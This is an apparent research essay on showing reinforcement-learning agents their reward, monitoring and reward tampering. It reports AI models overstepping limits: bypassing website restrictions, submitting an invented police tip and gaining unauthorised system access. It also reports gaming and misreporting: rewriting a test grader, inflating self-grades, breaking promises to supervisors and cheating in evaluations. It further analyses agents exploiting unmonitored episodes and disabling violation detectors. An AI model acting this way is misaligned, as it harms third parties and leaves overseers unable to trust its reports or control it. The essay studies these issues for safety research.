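The whisky is an item worth 5 points that makes 90% of the agent's later moves random. Drinking it lowers the visible reward from 44 to about 1, so the model can learn from that reward to avoid it, and Claude stopped drinking after one round. In the side-effects environment, the agent can push a box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. This earns 45 visible points, against 43 for the careful route, so an agent learning only from the visible reward would learn to push the box into the corner.

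The Boat Race result is stranger, because Claude went round the track correctly by default and then reasoned its way to a worse policy. Gallego describes this as reward hacking, but the new policy lowered the visible reward as well, from 10 to −5. It looks more as if Claude guessed wrong about where the points came from, which is easy to do after three episodes.

The results are more mixed than Gallego's conclusion that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. With Gemini, reward alone raised the median hidden score in the Absent Supervisor environment from 17 to 41, as high as with warnings, although one of the three runs stayed at 17. In the other two runs, Gemini avoided the tile whether or not the supervisor was there, probably because the reward includes the penalty when the supervisor is present. A model can generalise from a penalty it has read about to a case where the penalty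 is missing, though Claude, given the same information, did not.

One warning per episode gave the same final results as a warning for each step, though sometimes a round later. When half of the harmless steps also triggered a warning, Claude's hidden score fell by 15% on average, but by 59% in the Absent Supervisor environment. For a rule that the reward doesn't reflect, a crude and unreliable violation signal helped more than an exact numerical reward. These results don't address whether a visible reward also encourages reward-seeking.

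### Refusals on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what Claude sometimes did outside such controlled environments. It sorts the cases into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

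The model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted one form to a local police department, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It wrote that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but it left the fields for a name and contact details empty. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

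In these workarounds, when a restriction blocked one method, the model tried another instead of treating the refusal as a reason to stop. Because it changed its method, it had evidently made some use of the refusal, so a lack of feedback is a poor explanation for its persistence.

The police form is closer to missing feedback, since a website that accepts a false tip returns no error. But a model that knows what a police tip is should not need a penalty to learn that inventing evidence in a murder inquiry is against the rules.

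Persistence may also come from training on tasks with ambiguous error messages. "Access denied" may mean that this method doesn't work, or that the agent isn't supposed to have the data. In ordinary programming the first meaning is very common, and a good programmer tries something else. If a model is trained on many such tasks and rewarded for the outcome, each successful workaround becomes more likely, and the model learns to treat refusals as obstacles. Li and Shi's agents, trained only on outcomes, broke rules in nearly every episode while completing their tasks. This shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not that it caused Claude's persistence.

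The models may also have ignored feedback that was clear enough. GPT-5-mini kept going back and forth after noting that it was doing so, and Li and Shi's model never read the access file mentioned in its prompt.

In a more serious group of incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that in four of the incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that believes it is in such a simulation may not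 think it is breaking any rules. These explanations don't necessarily apply to the cases in the October report, which Anthropic considers significantly less severe.

The company also looked for similar incidents by scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This suggests that such severe incidents are rare among those transcripts, but counting them doesn't identify their cause.

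To show that a model persists after a refusal because it cannot see the penalty, an investigator would first have to establish that training penalised the behaviour. They could then restart the same episodes from the moment of the refusal, include the penalty in the context in only some runs, and compare how often the model persists. The same evidence would be needed for a language model that repeats an illegal chess move after a retry. The game record shows the repetition, but the cause might be a prompt that left out the rejected move, a refusal that the model ignored, or a misunderstanding of the board position that no penalty would have corrected.

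## Arguments and tests on showing an agent its reward

One reason to show an agent its reward is that, when nothing else reveals a rule, the agent can stop repeating an illegal action only if its policy receives the penalty. The main argument against showing the reward is that the agent might come to care about the reward signal itself and interfere with it.

Both points came up in a 2019 online discussion about AI safety. One participant imagined people with a small light in the corner of their vision that came on whenever they did something to increase the number or fitness of their descendants. They would still have to make their own plans, but the light would probably help them judge which plans were promising. However, they might also come to care about the light, and later discover that a physical device controlled it. An agent that observes its reward might likewise judge its options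 better during a task, but it might also develop goals aimed at the reward and tamper with whatever produces it.

Another participant objected that many rewards arrive only at the end of an episode, when it is too late to show them to the agent. For example, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, learned from a single reward at the end of each game. The same person suggested joining several episodes into a longer one, so that the agent can observe the rewards from earlier episodes during later ones. RL² already worked much like this.

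Designers would also have to remove the reward eventually if the agent is to work unsupervised. In the ten-step game with a hidden rule, the best policy that receives penalties plays A first and switches to B after a penalty. If its penalty input is stuck at zero after training, it never switches, so it plays A ten times even when A is illegal. It then averages three illegal actions per episode, as many as a policy that never received penalties.

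### Episodes without monitoring

Suppose someone monitors a random half of the episodes in the ten-step game, and the game subtracts and shows penalties only in those. The agent can't tell which episodes are monitored.

The best policy still starts with A and switches to B if a penalty appears. If no penalty appears, either A is legal or nobody is monitoring. In both cases A will bring no penalty for the rest of the episode, so the agent keeps playing it. It acts as if A were legal, although the probability that A is illegal has only fallen from 30% to about 18% (0.15/0.85).

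| | Illegal actions per episode | Return that the game records |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored half | 0.3 | 9.4 |
| Unmonitored half | 3 | 10 |
| Average | 1.65 | 9.7 |

With full monitoring, the agent would average 0.3 illegal actions and a return of 9.4. Partial monitoring therefore gives a better recorded score and more than five times as many violations.

Now suppose that an auditor finds the remaining violations after each episode, so the training algorithm receives every penalty but the agent still observes only half of them. With a penalty of 2, the best policy stays the same, because A is still more likely to be legal than B. But a larger penalty can now make the agent cautious. With a penalty of 7 and the option of waiting, the best policy tries A once and waits if it observes no penalty, because another A would return 1 − 7 × 0.18, or about −0.2, on average. This policy averages 0.3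 illegal actions per episode, but waits for nine steps in 85% of episodes. Without the auditor, the agent would average 1.65 illegal actions, because if it observes no penalty on the first step, it risks no penalty by continuing.

### Changing the displayed reward after training

Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, proposed a way to test whether an agent comes to pursue a reward it can observe. The designer trains an agent, preferably one with memory, whose input includes the reward from its previous step. After training, the designer changes the displayed reward and measures whether the agent still performs well on the original one. For comparison, the designer trains a second agent that observes no reward and a third that observes in advance the reward each action would earn.

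| Result after the change | What Hubinger would infer |
|---|---|
| The agent does well by the original reward only | Training put the goal into the agent's weights |
| The agent does well by neither reward | The same |
| The agent does well by the new displayed reward only | The agent's goal refers to the display |

The last result would interest Hubinger most, who wants to know when training produces agents whose goals refer to something in their environment. Possible extensions include adding noise to the display or replacing the reward with the output of a random neural network that takes the reward as input.

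The ten-step game shows a difficulty in interpreting this test. Suppose an agent follows the policy that switches after a penalty, but the sign of the displayed reward is reversed. If A is legal, the agent plays A, observes −1, switches to B and plays it illegally nine times. If A is illegal, the agent plays A, observes +1 and keeps playing A for all ten steps. On average it takes 9.3 illegal actions, for a return of 8.6 under the displayed reward and −8.6 under the original reward.

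By Hubinger's criterion, this agent's goal refers to the display. But an agent that cared only about obeying the rule, and used the displayed number to learn the rule, would act the same way. A designer could tell the two agents apart by giving them evidence that the display is faulty, or by offering them an action that jams the display at a high number.

The result should also depend on the task. An agent in the Taxi game can learn from its observation which actions are illegal, so it has little need to read the display. In a test related to Hubinger's, Wang and colleagues removed the reward from their policy's input. This test shows that the policy used the reward, but not whether the reward was its goal.

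### Reward as evidence and reward as a target

A displayed reward can be evidence of what is valuable without being valuable itself. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the *observed* reward, which the agent receives. An agent that is unsure of the reward function can use past rewards to learn about it.

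*Reward tampering* means inappropriately influencing the process that produces the reward. Everitt and colleagues divide it into two types. Their running example is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid and earns the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. In the first type of tampering, the agent could change the program that calculates the reward, so that rocks count in its favour. In the second, it could falsify the program's information about the grid, so that a rock registers as a diamond. An agent that finds an unintended way to score but leaves the reward process intact isn't tampering.

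On their account, tampering is useful to an agent that maximises observed reward when the agent can tamper and doing so increases that reward. They analyse these conditions with diagrams in which arrows show what influences what. If a quantity affects the agent's objective only by informing the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. An agent that uses a displayed reward purely as evidence therefore has no reason to falsify it, and may have a reason to make it more accurate.

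Suppose the ten-step game has an action C, which jams the display at +1 from that step on but gives no reward. An agent that wants high displayed numbers should play C at once, for a displayed total of 10 against 9.4 for honest play, while an agent that uses the display as evidence should not play it. Training might produce either kind of agent, depending partly on which number the training algorithm receives. If that number comes from the display, C gets the highest return and training reinforces it, but if it comes from a separate record that the agent can't reach, training discourages C. A designer who shows the agent its reward should therefore use such a record for training instead of the display.

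Hiding the reward doesn't prevent tampering. The Qwen model that redefined `run_tests()` changed its own grader, even though it never received a score during the task. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models often learn to exploit loopholes in four training games, including one about reward tampering and one about self-evaluation. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) found that models grading their own work inflated their grades when the grades determined their reward. The models evaluated themselves the same way in every condition, so the likely cause was their control over the reward.

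Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent optimises its reward, which leaves open whether training on rewards produces such an agent.

### Does training on rewards produce agents that want reward?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that we shouldn't expect a trained agent to make reward its goal. Like Ringer's post, his argument starts from the fact that reward goes to the training algorithm. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and nothing about this makes reward the agent's goal. A robot rewarded for picking up rubbish might come to care about picking up rubbish. If it then found a button that produced reward directly, and understood that pressing the button would train it to press the button again, it would have a reason not to press it. Turner concluded that designers should stop looking for a reward function that is safe to maximise and instead study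 what kinds of reasoning their rewards reinforce.

Turner accepted that this account of reward as reinforcement describes policy-gradient methods better than deep Q-networks, which learn to predict returns. Turner also expected policies early and midway through training to be collections of heuristics that apply in different contexts, rather than a single line of reasoning about one goal. A sympathetic reader suggested softening the conclusion from "the agent won't try to maximize reward" to "won't necessarily".

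The most important reply was that gradient descent should, over time, select for agents that choose the actions they expect to be rewarded. If an agent understands its situation well, this will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task, because the most rewarded actions sometimes differ from those that complete the task. Turner's supporters answered that an agent might never explore the cases where they differ. The critic replied that this would prevent the selection effect only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition.

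The order of events could still help Turner's case. Early in training, reward and task completion may go together so closely that the agent could come to want either or both. By the time they diverge, an agent that wants to complete the task may be capable enough to avoid experiences that would change its goals. This depends on the agent becoming that capable before the divergence matters, but the Qwen model found its loophole within 200 training steps.

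Others thought the basic point was familiar. One of them had co-written a 2019 paper arguing that nobody knew how to train an agent that optimises a specified reward. Turner was right that we can't infer an agent's goal from the fact that it was trained with reward. But his argument gives no strong reason to think that reward-seeking won't develop, and we need experiments to find out whether it does.

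### Measuring reward-seeking in language models

A *reward-seeking* agent chooses actions according to what it believes its grader rewards. Such an agent is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a well-intentioned agent would then behave the same way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their graders.

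They could have stated the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a model might disbelieve them or suspect a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 took such a prompt for a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. So they put the beliefs into the weights:

1. They wrote descriptions of two opposite fictional worlds. In one, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python) and users prefer for-loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
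2. A language model expanded these into news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents, about 4,600 for each party's preference. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how AI models respond, so a model couldn't simply imitate them.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each world.
4. Both copies did the same coding tasks, and the researchers compared their choices.

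If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is the share of answers with feature $f$ when the grader $G$ prefers it and the other party $D$ prefers the opposite, the measure is

$$\Delta_f = \mathrm{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f), \qquad \mathrm{logit}\,p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The logarithm keeps the measure useful near 0% and 100%. For example, a rise from 90% to 99% counts as much as one from 50% to about 92%, because both multiply the odds by 11.

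The test had to set two parties against each other, because an earlier version with only one party changed the model's beliefs about more than that party. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would want to follow EU law, and started using comprehensions.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three matters of coding style in 14 evaluations, with about 1,800 samples for each evaluation and pair of parties. On average, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the grader wasn't one of the two parties, the measure changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger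 in some evaluations than in others.

They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't complete its task without it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task completed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, and the last column applies the formula to these percentages.

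| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards completion didn't create the dishonesty. The opposite belief removed most of it. The early model broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, possibly because both sets made honesty more prominent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a second test, where the model suffered negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

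To check the method, they trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in their graders. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. The effect was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, which Redwood says had taken up the exploits less strongly.

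These experiments show that a model can act on a reward it never observes during the task. It needs only a belief about what its grader rewards, which it can get from training documents or infer from the task. Hiding the reward is therefore weak protection against reward-seeking in a language model. It may work much better for a small network trained from scratch in a grid environment, since that network has not been trained on any text about graders.

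Such beliefs can also affect whether a model repeats a violation. A model that expects a penalty for an illegal action can avoid the action without ever being penalized. But if it wrongly believes that its grader rewards the action, and it never observes the penalty, it may repeat the action throughout the episode.

The experiments didn't test whether showing a model its reward would make it more reward-seeking. They also don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal. Some difference between the documents may have favoured one party. In some environments, the models often failed to recall the new beliefs.

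The upward trend may also be specific to certain training runs. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways besides their training rewards, so this doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence that such training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

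### Tasks that look graded

A critic who uses GPT-5.6 Sol almost every day argued that reward-seeking depends strongly on context. The evaluation organisation METR had found that the model cheated too often for METR to give it a meaningful score. A model that always behaved like that would be nearly useless, but the critic had never clearly seen it cheat in ordinary work. The critic argued that models learn to behave one way on tasks that look as if they will be graded, and can behave quite differently elsewhere.

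The critic also distinguished flexible pursuit of reward from reflexes learned from reward. A flexible reward-seeker changes its behaviour when it learns that the grader rewards something else, whereas a reflex persists. For instance, a model may correctly explain why one of its verbal habits annoys the user and then repeat it. If a repeated illegal action is a reflex, showing the model its penalty may not stop it.

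One of Højmark's co-authors replied that evidence from many models contradicted the critic's thesis, and that other users regularly saw models cheat in everyday coding. Developers probably also use models to grade open-ended work such as software design, so good behaviour there may come from direct training. The critic, who already accepted that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants, answered that the essay had described the resulting behaviour as dependent on context, not universal. The co-author thought this was a much weaker claim than the essay had suggested.

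They largely agree on that weaker claim. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on particular kinds of input, and they mainly tested coding because they expected to find it there. The critic's experience is good evidence that models don't seek reward in the same obvious way everywhere, but one person's use can't show how often they seek it.

Another reader suggested the relevant difference might be supervision. Graded tasks tend to be long and autonomous, while in ordinary use people check in often and correct mistakes. To separate these explanations, a researcher could keep the task and its length the same and vary only the signs of grading and the frequency of human messages.

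### More varied training

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that training on more kinds of task makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. It uses a mathematical toy model to argue that developers who diversify training to prevent reward-seeking could instead encourage it.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model completes 1,000 rewarded attempts, split evenly across its environments, and each reward raises the relative weight of the strategy behind it by 1%. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced only there, while the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of them. Suppose also that the general strategy starts with a thousandth of the weight of each trick, and that each strategy's final weight is calculated as if the model used it on every attempt where it works. With one environment, the ratio of the general strategy's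 weight to the trick's stays at 1 to 1,000. With two, each trick gets 500 rewards and the general strategy gets 1,000, which brings the ratio to about 1 to 7. With ten, the general strategy ends up with about eight times the weight of each trick.

In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can dominate after sufficiently diverse training even if it starts out very improbable. Researchers may soon be able to test such arguments on real models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

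But sincerely trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy. Varied tasks favour reward-seeking over it only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, so more varied tasks may also need more accurate graders. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of several motivations that training could favour in this way, and not an especially privileged one.

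### Showing the rule or the violation without the score

A designer can give the agent the information in a penalty without showing it the number. In the ten-step game, a violation signal after each illegal action allows a return of 9.4, the same as showing the penalty itself. Stating the rule at the start allows 10. Gallego's one-bit warnings helped language models with dangers that the visible reward didn't reflect.

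This leaves the agent no running score to pursue, which addresses part of the worry from 2019. But the violation signal still comes from a detector, and the agent may be able to interfere with it. Suppose the agent in the ten-step game can spend its first step disabling the detector, earning nothing on that step, and that the training algorithm relies on the same detector. The agent can then play A for nine steps without a penalty, for a return of 9. If it leaves the detector on, its expected return is 10 − 0.3$c$, where $c$ is the size of the penalty. That is 9.4 with a penalty of 2, but it falls below 9 once the penalty exceeds about 3.3. Disabling the detector then gives the higher return, whether the agent observes the penalty as a number, only a warning, or neither.

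If the agent knows the rule from the start, it can earn 10 by obeying, so it has no reason to disable the detector. Stating the rule is therefore better in this game, as long as the designer knows what the rule is. The agent would again have a reason to disable the detector if breaking the rule earned more than keeping it.

Stating a rule also isn't enough if the model believes its grader rewards breaking it. In the honesty experiment, the late o3 model broke its promise 87% of the time when it had read both that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty and that the grader rewarded completion. The training reward has to support the stated rule, including in episodes that nobody monitors live.

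When the detector is off, the input should read "not checked" rather than "no violation". Otherwise the agent may take the lack of a detected violation as permission, as in the half-monitored game. But the agent can also use this label to recognise when it is not being monitored, so the label is safe only if training has also penalised violations in unchecked episodes, for example through later audits.
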